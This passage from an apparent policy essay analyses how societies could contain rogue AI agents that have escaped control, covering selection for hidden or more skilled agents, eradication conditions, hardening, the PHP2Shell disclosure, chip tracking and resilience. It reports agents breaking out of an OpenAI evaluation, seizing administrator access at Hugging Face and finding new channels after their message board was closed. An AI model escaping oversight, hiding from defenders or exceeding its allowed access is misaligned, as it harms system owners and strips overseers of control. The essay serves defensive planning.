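Real agents with the same weights could still differ in their instructions, notes, tools or supporting code, and might copy these along with the model. The Toronto worm had some of these features, but the researchers never removed copies during their runs, so the experiment couldn't show whether removal selects for agents that hide better.

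AI systems would also have sources of variation that most organisms lack. HUN-REN's account notes that they could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* says a language model could find and incorporate existing code that helps it survive, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Some adaptation wouldn't require selection over generations. When OpenAI closed its agents' message board, the agents found another way to communicate within days.

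The model of spread gives an idea of how fast selection could be. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, ordinary ones (x) and hidden ones (y), which spread equally well and compete for the same empty hosts. Defenders clear them at the rates rₓ and rᵧ. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

d ln(y/x)/dt = rₓ − rᵧ

The hidden agents' advantage depends only on how much more easily defenders find ordinary agents, because the spread rate and the number of usable hosts cancel out.

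In the earlier example, with β = 0.5, H = 0.6 and agents on 0.4 of all hosts, suppose that 1% of the agents are hidden. Defenders raise the removal rate for ordinary agents from 0.1 to 0.4 a week, above the 0.3 needed for elimination, but the rate for hidden agents stays at 0.1. The occupied share falls to about 0.06 after 14 weeks, and the campaign appears to be succeeding. The share then rises again as the hidden agents spread into the vacated hosts. By week 40 it is above 0.35 and heading back to 0.4, and almost all of the agents are hidden. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

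The defenders in this example have no more occupied hosts than when they started, but the agents are now harder to deal with. To eliminate them by removal alone, the defenders would need to clear hidden agents at a rate of 0.3 a week. Alternatively, they could cut H to just under 0.2, and the existing rate of 0.1 would then be enough.

Hiding probably also slows an agent's spread, because an agent that avoids attention can't attack as many machines. If hidden agents spread at half the normal rate, they would settle on 20% of hosts in this example instead of 40%. Selection could then leave defenders with a smaller population of agents that is harder to find.

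Hardening also selects for better hackers, because patching known flaws does little against agents that can discover new ones. Suppose patching cuts the share of hosts that ordinary agents can use from 0.6 to 0.3, while better hackers can still use 0.6. While few hosts are occupied, the ratio of better hackers to ordinary agents grows at 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 a week, so it doubles in less than five weeks. Some kinds of hardening avoid this effect. For example, disconnecting an unneeded machine takes a host away from every agent, however skilled.

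Hardening and removal can both favour tougher agents, so the argument about selection is not a reason to choose hardening over removal. It is a better reason to combine them, because an agent that has to be good at both hiding and finding new flaws is probably rarer than one that needs only one of these abilities.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI is a Darwinian threat yet. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and less attention to the threshold of human-level intelligence. They disagree largely over whether AI is still domesticated, meaning that people choose which systems to copy. People clearly do choose which commercial systems to copy. Boudry's objection has less force against a population of AI agents that has already escaped, but nobody has seen one, so there is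 no evidence of how fast it would evolve.

Removal can also get harder even if the agents don't evolve, because defenders clear the easy hosts first. The remaining agents are then mostly on computers whose owners don't respond, as Conficker was after six years, and they might be identical to the agents already deleted. A falling removal rate would therefore not be enough to show that agents were evolving to evade defenders.

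### When removal works

*Eradication or Control for Vertebrate Pests?* (Bomford and O'Brien, 1995) gives wildlife managers a checklist for deciding whether to attempt an eradication. Three conditions are essential: managers must remove animals faster than the population can replace them at every population size, stop new ones from arriving, and put every animal that can breed at risk. It also helps if managers can detect the last few animals, if the benefits outweigh the costs, and if the public and the authorities support the attempt. The table applies the essential conditions and the one on detection to rogue agents. Its judgements are inferences from the cases above.

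| Condition | Inside one company's network | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces growth at every population size | Likely in early 2026, once the company was actively investigating | Unproven, and hardest for the last few copies |
| No new agents arrive | The company can pause its own launches | Anybody can start an agent with a downloadable model |
| Every copy is within reach | The company has authority over the machines | Some owners won't respond and some governments won't cooperate |
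| Defenders can detect the last few | Difficult even with full access to the logs | Nobody can inspect every host |

An AI company's network is therefore the closest equivalent to an island. It has a boundary, although agents crossed one in July, and a single organisation can order a shutdown everywhere inside it. Hospitals and universities have similar authority over smaller networks, so they could remove the agents there even if others survived elsewhere. Like the organisations that Kephart and White studied, they would then face occasional arrivals from outside.

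Removing rogue agents from the open internet is more likely to work if they all depend on something that defenders can control. Agents that use stolen keys to a paid AI service would stop when the company revoked the keys, however many machines they had entered. Agents that all rented computers from a few cloud companies would stop if those companies were willing to close the accounts. Agents that had spread to different models and different kinds of host would have no such shared dependency.

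Timing affects almost all of these conditions. A small, recent population has had less time to diversify and reach computers that nobody looks after, and defenders may still be able to trace all of its copies from where it began. Later, they may have to settle for suppression, which can prevent a great deal of harm. But they would have to keep suppressing the agents indefinitely, and the effort required depends on how many computers the remaining agents can move into.

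## Can better-secured computers deny rogue AI agents places to run?

Rogue agents can use almost any computer to steal passwords or reach other machines, but they need powerful chips to run a large model, and they might rent those chips instead of breaking into computers that have them. Defenders therefore have to make computers harder to take over and computing power harder for rogue agents to rent.

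### What each measure takes away

| Measure | What agents lose | What agents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Ways in through known flaws | Use unknown flaws or stolen passwords |
| Dividing a network into segments | Direct routes from one captured machine to all the others | Attack the guarded links between segments |
| Limiting and rotating credentials | Keys that open many systems or work for months | Steal fresh keys from a machine they control |
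| Removing unneeded software | Every flaw in that software, known or not | Attack the software that remains |
| Identity checks on customers who rent AI chips | Anonymous computing power | Use a false identity or a hijacked account |
| Tracking AI chips | Data-centre chips that nobody supervises | Use gaming chips, or break into a lawful data centre |

Patching works only after somebody has found the flaw. The next three measures don't have that limitation, which matters when agents can find flaws that nobody else knows about. A server that doesn't have a program installed is safe from all of that program's flaws, including undiscovered ones.

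Segmentation slows spread even when every machine is still vulnerable. In the Toronto experiment, any of the 33 machines could reach any other, giving 528 connected pairs. Splitting them into three sealed groups of 11 would leave 165 pairs, and a worm released in one group could take at most 11 machines. Real networks can't be sealed this completely, because staff need to move data between departments, but defenders can watch a few links much more closely than hundreds. In the model of spread, segmentation mostly lowers β, the spread rate, rather than H, the share of usable hosts.

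Key rotation helps more when defenders do it more often. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, so a 90-day schedule would hardly have affected them. Keys that expire after an hour would have forced them to keep stealing new ones, unless they could also take control of the system that issues the keys.

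### The gap between a patch and an attack

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers breaches up to October 2024, suggests how much patching could achieve against ordinary intruders. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20% of breaches, a third more than a year earlier, and with stolen credentials in 22%. During the year, owners fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, and the median fix took 32 days.

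Attackers are often much faster. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 159 flaws first reported as exploited in early 2025, and attackers had used 28% of them within a day of disclosure.

In July 2026, WordPress, the software behind many websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site without a password. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), a note from a university security centre, reports that attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later. CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* reports that VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen working examples of the attack within two days and confirmed real attacks within three. The first figure may include attempted attacks, and the second only confirmed ones. Both periods are far shorter than 32 days.

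If the same fraction of the remaining owners patched each day and half had finished after 32 days, 98% would still be exposed after one day and 86% after a week. Actual patching is less even, because large hosting companies can update thousands of sites at once while some owners never update.

A late patch may also fail to remove an intruder. CybelAngel points out that attackers who exploited the WordPress flaw could install a hidden way back in and keep their access long after the owner fixed the flaw.

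When developers publish a patch, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what they fixed. AI models make this faster, which gives developers a strong reason to distribute fixes privately before announcing them.

### What AI adds to defence

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the competitors' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

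These results are more than a year old, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then. The results still show that an automated system could often both report a flaw and patch it. But it is easier to produce a patch that passes a competition's tests than one that the maintainers of a large project will accept, because maintainers also have to consider other software that relies on the old behaviour.

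In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. To give defenders a head start, it let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The model may therefore have been more useful for showing which known bugs were dangerous than for discovering new ones. That would still help a team with more bug reports than it can handle.

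The head start lasted only two months, until Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months is enough time to find many flaws, but perhaps not to repair the difficult ones.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Patch the Planet, which gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). One of those projects was PHP, and its experience is the most detailed public test so far of whether defenders can use such a head start.

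### How researchers found the PHP2Shell flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), both flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request uses.

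The first flaw was that if a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave some data half-built and later treat it as valid. In one common setup, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, so even a site with no bugs in its own code was vulnerable. The second flaw let one request use memory that had belonged to an earlier one.

A PHP developer noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing an issue from the first outside audit of PHP in years. Somebody suggested how an attack might work, but nobody found a practical route. Two years later, three teams turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* gives the view of an engineer who worked on the audit and had reported two problems in this part of the code, one of them filed as just a crash. The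 code hadn't changed since then, and the engineer concludes that examining it had become easier.

Earlier in 2026, the Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. The Foundation doesn't say that this scan found the dangerous version of the flaw, and it credits later reports with making the full impact clear. The security firm Calif began its own audit under Patch the Planet on July 30 and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on August 24.

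In 2024 the PHP security team had several competing repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. Because writing code was not the main obstacle, an AI system that wrote patches might only have given the team more options to disagree about.

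After the reports arrived in August, the Foundation made the fix its top priority and paid several people to work on it full time. The fix still took ten weeks to reach a public release. That is reasonable for a delicate change to software that runs most of the web, but it is longer than the two months that Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public.

### How the secret came out

The plan was to give the fix to the companies that host the most websites before anyone published it. A member of the Foundation's board said that almost 100 vendors were taking part (Barnes 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

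Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open-source software, joined late. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that one of the original researchers told the company on October 16 that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the flaw by itself that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. Knowing which program to search made this easier, but any attacker who heard the same rumour could have run the same search.

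Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the announcement (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). Whittaker (2026) suggests in *PHP had a rough week for security* that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

The official reference numbers for the flaws began to circulate online on the afternoon of October 20. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, writes that the leak included no technical details, gave the wrong release time and overstated the severity. The Foundation moved the release from October 22 to October 21. It didn't release the fix immediately because the groups that package PHP for users weren't ready, and many people would have learned of the danger without an easy way to update. That evening, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack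 working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

Chainguard then published its fixed version at 07:41 UTC on October 21, about six hours before everyone else. Lorenc says that other security companies had confirmed attacks in the wild. Nils Adermann, the board member, says those companies had seen only failed attempts. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

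However, the case for secrecy gets weaker as AI models improve. An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and Chainguard needed one night to find it. But if every vendor releases its fix as soon as it is ready, attackers can work out the flaw from the first fix and use it against customers of the slowest vendor. The best response may be shorter embargoes, which would require vendors to package and install fixes in days rather than weeks.

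### What followed the patches

Many websites went offline as a precaution before the release, according to Krazit. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass exploitation attempts began shortly afterwards. But the wave of successful attacks that many people expected didn't come.

By October 29 the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, also describes a more serious case. Another company, Dream, said that a Chinese group had used PHP2Shell to run commands on a large vendor's firewalls, then used a separate Linux flaw to take full control. The affected machines allegedly included servers connected with the US government, which had already given federal agencies until October 29 to install the patches.

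Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported a day later that attackers had taken full control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls but hadn't compromised any WordPress site. Ordinary websites had been the main worry, but the attackers captured products that organisations buy to protect their networks. A captured firewall is particularly bad for hardening because it often guards the link between network segments.

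It is hard to say how much patching contributed. Whittaker thinks the coordinated release worked, because it probably protected many servers, but that defenders were also lucky, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. In an informal note, the analyst Sanabria judged that none of the public attack programs worked. Calif and Trail of Bits, a security firm that had also been auditing PHP, apparently had working ones but didn't release them. Some companies also blocked suspicious requests before they reached unpatched servers.

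Because few attacks succeeded, some people have asked whether the response was excessive, a question *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) raised in early December. Either a false alarm or a successful repair could explain the small number of break-ins. But the firewall attacks show that the flaws could be exploited, and three independent teams had already built working attacks.

The difficulty of exploiting the flaws is the least reassuring explanation when it comes to rogue agents. It held back attackers who lacked the skill or patience to build a working attack, and a capable agent may have plenty of both. There is no mention in the reports of rogue agents taking part, so PHP2Shell is better evidence of how fast defenders can repair a widespread weakness than of how agents would have used it.

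Owners who installed the October patches also had to patch again four weeks later. Two days after those patches came out, someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw. On November 19, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) described the fix for that flaw as still forthcoming. Later that day, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the original PHP2Shell repair was incomplete.

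### More reports than people to read them

A large number of vulnerability reports can slow repairs. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes that team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. From July 1 to mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or described problems nobody could reproduce. AI tools help the team group and check reports, but a person makes every decision.

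Lorenc says that Chainguard has been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. If finding flaws becomes easy for everybody but deciding how to fix them still takes a lot of work, defenders can know about far more weaknesses than they can close. In the model of spread, discoveries by defenders as well as agents would then raise the rate at which hosts become usable, because agents can learn from reports that defenders have published but not acted on.

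This makes funding for maintainers unusually valuable. The Foundation says that without its funding, it couldn't have had several people working full time on PHP2Shell. Whittaker notes that reports to the Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay in proportion to their use. The 2024 delay suggests that maintainers need a way to settle disagreements as well as more money. The security team has since started allowing majority decisions.

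### Computers that will not get a patch

Most servers couldn't simply install the PHP fix when it came out. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, examined internet-facing PHP services that disclose their version and found that 73.5% ran version 8.1 or older, for which PHP released no fixed versions. PHP published repaired source code for three of the older versions, but owners would have to build it themselves. Some suppliers adapted the fix for their own customers.

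That percentage may overstate the problem, since careful administrators often hide the version number and an adapted fix may not change it. Still, at the end of October, Arghire wrote that more than 22.6 million exposed systems might be affected.

Owners may also not know they have PHP. Manufacturers put it inside firewalls, telephone systems, storage devices and home routers, some of them 12 years old, according to Sanabria. Updating a WordPress site doesn't update the PHP it runs on. Schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch even the software they know about, often because stopping a machine would interrupt a service or because the supplier must approve each change.

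For these machines, the other measures matter more than patching. A hospital can put an old scanner on its own network segment, with no route to the internet and no stored passwords for other systems. Sanabria considers PHP inside old devices a low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach the devices. But an attacker who controls a machine on the same network can reach them, so this protection fails if the only barrier is around the building's entire network.

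Most old devices are too weak to run a capable model, but a rogue population could still use them to hide, as the KV Botnet used old routers, or to reach something more valuable. To stop the population from growing, defenders would do better to start with machines that have powerful chips, and with the accounts that control them.

### How much hardware does a capable agent need?

If Thickstun is right that the smartest models need massive data centres, hardening looks more promising. Securing every computer in the world is impossible, but most of the few thousand large data centres belong to companies that can afford good security. If only those data centres could host a dangerous agent, H would be small even without any patching.

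The main constraint is memory. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and engineers commonly compress each weight to about four bits, or half a byte. At that size, a model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes, plus room for the text it is working on. One server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs would hold it. A model with 30 billion weights needs about 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming GPU has.

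The term "data centre" can cover very different amounts of hardware. Training a leading model or serving it to millions of customers takes an enormous cluster, but running one copy may take only a single expensive server. Many universities and medium-sized companies have servers like that, and not all of them secure their servers as well as a large cloud company does.

Smaller models are also catching up with older large ones. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, Epoch AI (2025) compared benchmark scores and found that open models that run on one high-end gaming GPU matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If the lag has stayed about the same, models as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would run on gaming computers around the middle of 2027.

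The lag may be longer for rogue agents. Developers can tune small models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at long, unfamiliar tasks such as running a hidden operation for months. A single GPU also produces text more slowly than a data centre, and the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working at once. But the Toronto worm needed only a model that fits on one high-end GPU, and a group of agents could divide the work, with a few large models planning and many small ones breaking in.

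Thickstun's argument is therefore strongest for the current best model and weakens over time for any fixed level of ability. The number of hosts that can run the best model may stay small, while the number that can run a model good enough to break into an ordinary company keeps growing. Defenders can probably rely on the hardware shortage to slow the most capable escaped agents for a while, but they can't rely on it to keep out the kinds of agents that were dangerous a year ago.

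### Checking who rents and owns AI chips

Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to rent a powerful computer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large AI models. The proposal was aimed at foreign developers, and a rogue agent wouldn't have to train anything. It could rent one server at a time under many names and stay below the reporting threshold.

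A check designed for rogue agents would therefore have to cover smaller rentals and establish whether a responsible person is behind the account. That would add cost and reduce privacy for many honest customers. It could also fail if an agent took over a real customer's account, because that customer would already have passed the check. Cloud companies would still have to notice changes in how an account is used.

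In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to go further and track the chips themselves. They compare advanced AI chips to nuclear weapons materials, which governments already try to account for. Sellers would need to record who buys and resells high-end chips, and inspectors could check that the chips are where their owners say. The chips' built-in software could also confirm their location and stop them from working outside approved conditions.

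The nuclear comparison is useful because relatively few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments know where to start counting them. It is weaker in other ways, because enriching uranium takes a large, conspicuous plant, whereas anyone can copy an openly released model for free and buy the chips that run smaller models in ordinary shops. Much of *Superintelligence Strategy*'s plan for chips also aims to keep them from hostile people, but an agent running on stolen computing time in a registered data centre would pass a location check, because the chip would be where it should be.

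Being able to switch chips off remotely would also help authorities remove rogue agents, since they could stop a whole hijacked cluster without waiting for its owner. But the switch would be a very attractive target, because an agent or hostile state that controlled it could disable the computers that defenders rely on. The system that operates the switch would therefore need better protection than the chips themselves.

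Location tracking would take years to cover most chips. New rules can require location features in unsold chips, but manufacturers have already shipped millions of data-centre GPUs without such a requirement. Identity checks on cloud customers could start sooner because cloud companies already have billing records and can close accounts. These checks would do nothing about an openly released model running on a computer its user owns.

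## Can sturdier infrastructure and institutions limit the harm?

Hardening will leave some computers open to rogue agents, so defenders also need resilience to keep an intrusion from becoming a disaster. In the model, resilience lowers φ, the fragility of services, but barely changes the number of occupied hosts.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers and stopped them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Jackson (2026) cites estimates that the crashes cost US firms more than $5 billion and cost about $13 billion worldwide, or roughly $1,500 per machine.

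CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. Some services took longer to recover than the computers did. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software couldn't keep up with the changes.

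An attack by rogue agents could be harder to recover from than the faulty update, which did its damage once, left people's data intact, and came from a supplier that wanted to help. Agents might delete backups or return to computers that staff had just restored. Suppose that every day technicians restore 100 computers and agents retake 10% of the working ones. The number of working computers then levels off at 1,000, even if the organisation owns 5,000. Resilience can keep services going while responders remove the agents, but full recovery may be impossible until the agents are gone.

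The failure also shows that hardening can make services more fragile, because customers had installed CrowdStrike's software to keep intruders out.

Suppliers can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to a small group of customers first. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the machines and waited two hours, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But attackers were using the WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after the patch came out, so a two-hour wait would have left most sites without a fix when the attacks began. Suppliers have to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of a late one, and a longer wait makes more sense when attackers don't yet know about the flaw.

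### Keeping services running

The harm from an outage depends on how many services stop, how much people can do without them, and how long the repairs take. Suppose a hospital loses its computers for ten days. If it can't work without them, it loses ten days of care. If staff can provide 60% of normal care on paper, it loses the equivalent of four days. If rehearsals also cut the outage to five days, the loss falls to two days.

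In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) recommend preparations of this kind against AI systems that would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They argue that states have reasons to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, and to deploy them before testing them fully. If a state lost control of an agent, that agent would be rogue, and defenders might never be sure they had found every copy.

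Dubber and Lazar therefore want operators to be able to run water and energy systems locally by hand. They also recommend non-digital copies of critical records, manual signalling systems, and recovery procedures that don't rely on a compromised network. They aren't proposing a general return to manual operation, and they acknowledge that much of this advice is old. They say operators have followed little of it because of cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in digital safeguards.

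A fallback also takes continuing work. Staff who haven't used the paper forms for years will be slow with them, and old equipment needs maintenance even when nobody is using it. Jackson warns that wider use of AI could remove fallbacks if operators redesign a system so that it can't function without AI.

A capable agent might also plan around a fallback. In a hypothetical attack that Dubber and Lazar describe, an agent breaks into an electoral commission, learns that it prints the voter rolls a week before the election, and deletes the files and their backups the day before printing. The commission could have protected itself by printing the rolls earlier, or by keeping one backup disconnected from its network, because an agent with administrator access can delete any backup it can reach.

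Using different suppliers also makes it less likely that all of a city's hospitals stop at once. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If every hospital uses the same one, there is a 1% chance that they all stop together. If half of them use a different supplier and failures are independent, that chance falls to 0.01%, although the chance that some of them stop rises to about 2%. This is usually a good trade, because the working hospitals can take patients from the others. Using different suppliers is less reliable against rogue agents, since they could attack both suppliers on purpose, and both suppliers' products might contain the same flawed component.

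Spare capacity and rehearsals matter outside hospitals too. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest, for example, backup power, plans for rapid repairs, and drills for restarting the electricity grid, but they don't compare these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested", so most estimates of how well they would work against rogue agents have to be based on other kinds of emergency.

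### Who has to report an incident

Other organisations can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard about. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion by choice. Lawmakers have begun to require some reports, but mainly from AI developers.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models, normally every three months.

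New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

The shorter deadline could make a large difference. If OpenAI had treated its first alert about the ExploitGym agents, on June 27, as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by June 30, eight days before the agents got out through the second flaw. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until July 12, when the attack on Hugging Face was nearly over.

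However, the July attack might not have counted under California's narrow definition. Loss of control of a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That might cover some of what OpenAI's agents did, but the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and lawyers could argue over whether ExploitGym was one.

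The law also doesn't require many of those who might notice a rogue agent first, such as hospitals and cloud companies, to report it. Members of the public can submit reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers don't have to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, which probably include the kind of small model that ran the Toronto worm.

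California's public records law doesn't cover these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as permitted recipients. Some secrecy is justified because a public report could help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw. But the agents' next target may be a private company, so officials need a way to warn likely targets without publishing the details.

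### Who can investigate and who can act

A report from the developer may also be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues could study the July attack because OpenAI invited them, and the companies in METR's assessment could withdraw without saying so. Air accident investigators in most countries don't need the airline's permission to investigate. Giving investigators similar powers over AI incidents would help other organisations learn which of their weaknesses to repair, even when the developer would prefer not to discuss the incident.

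During an emergency, it may be unclear who is allowed to act. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson expects that cutting off a data centre would be much more complicated if officials only suspected it was running a disruptive agent. They might have to negotiate with its owner, its customers and several agencies while the damage spread.

Legal authority also won't help if nobody can tell which machines to switch off. A data centre may run systems for many customers, and shutting it all down to stop an agent could also cut off a hospital's access to its records. Participants in RAND's crisis exercises ran into this difficulty. Jackson recommends that operators build ways to isolate one customer's systems, and that governments work out in advance whether their powers are sufficient.

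### When others pay for weak security

Organisations that are easy to attack often don't suffer all the resulting harm. If agents use a small supplier's computers to break into its customers' systems, the customers may suffer most of the damage. Jackson borrows the term "security externality" from research after the September 11 attacks for cases where one firm's choices put others at risk.

Insecure partners can also discourage a company from protecting itself. Suppose a company would lose $10 million in an outage and has a 10% chance each year of a direct attack that causes one. Removing that risk is worth $1 million a year. But if there is also an independent 50% chance each year that a failure at one of its partners will cause an outage, removing the risk of a direct attack only lowers the total chance of an outage from 55% to 50%, which is worth $500,000 a year.

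If the repair costs $700,000 a year, the company should pay for it only when its partners are secure. The partners may face the same choice, so all the companies could stay insecure even though they would all be better off if everyone paid. These figures also exclude the harm that the company's own failure would do to its partners, so the repair is worth more to society than to the company.

Jackson suggests that firms could form coalitions to coordinate their protection, and that liability and insurance rules could reward firms for becoming more resilient. But insurers may struggle to price this coverage because they have little experience of AI incidents, and one agent could hit many of their customers at once. Jackson notes that governments faced a similar problem with terrorism insurance after 2001 and helped cover the largest losses.

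### The case for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on AI developers will become less effective as powerful models get cheaper. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build or modify a dangerous model, society needs defences that work regardless of who made it.

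They divide these measures into avoidance, which makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly; defence, which makes it less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. Only remedy closely matches what this comparison calls resilience, and much of the rest is hardening. They also use "resilience" more broadly, for society's ability to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work.

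In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose relying on "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, because a leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat those limits all at once. They favour resilience, which spreads the defence across many organisations so that one failure does less damage. They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of the groups to help however AI develops. Measures in those three groups include stronger democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

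In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended this position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify government limits on what companies can release. They respond that people dealt with earlier computer worms by improving software and patching it faster, without restricting access to computers. They accept that the transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

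This history supports repair, but mostly in the form of hardening. Better browsers and faster patches kept worms out, but their success is weak evidence of how well a hospital copes once an intruder is inside. Kapoor and Narayanan compare resilience with restrictions on AI companies, a kind of source control, so their argument doesn't show that resilience is better than removing agents.

Jackson's case is partly about international competition. If AI accidents become common, a country that adopts AI later but handles the accidents better could overtake the leader. The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact unexpectedly and people have little time to intervene.

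Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings two countries benefits of 100 a year each, and AI incidents cost the leader 95, for a net gain of 5. If greater resilience makes the other country's costs 5% lower, it gains 9.75 a year. Starting five years later, it overtakes the leader's total gains about ten years after the leader began. But if incidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the same 5% saving is worth 0.5 a year, and catching up would take about 900 years. Jackson also thinks resilience matters less where the costs are small, so the competitive argument is strongest if AI incidents turn out to be very expensive.

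Jackson also argues that most resilience measures don't require anyone to know who caused an incident, a point that applies more directly to rogue agents. Shutting agents down at their source does require that knowledge, but a hospital can switch to paper before investigators have worked out whether criminals, a foreign state or an uncontrolled AI system shut down its computers.

### Would resilience encourage carelessness?

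If society gets better at absorbing AI incidents, developers may put less effort into preventing them. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, if better backups halve the harm from each incident, but developers respond by taking risks that double the number of incidents, total harm stays the same and the public has also paid for the backups.

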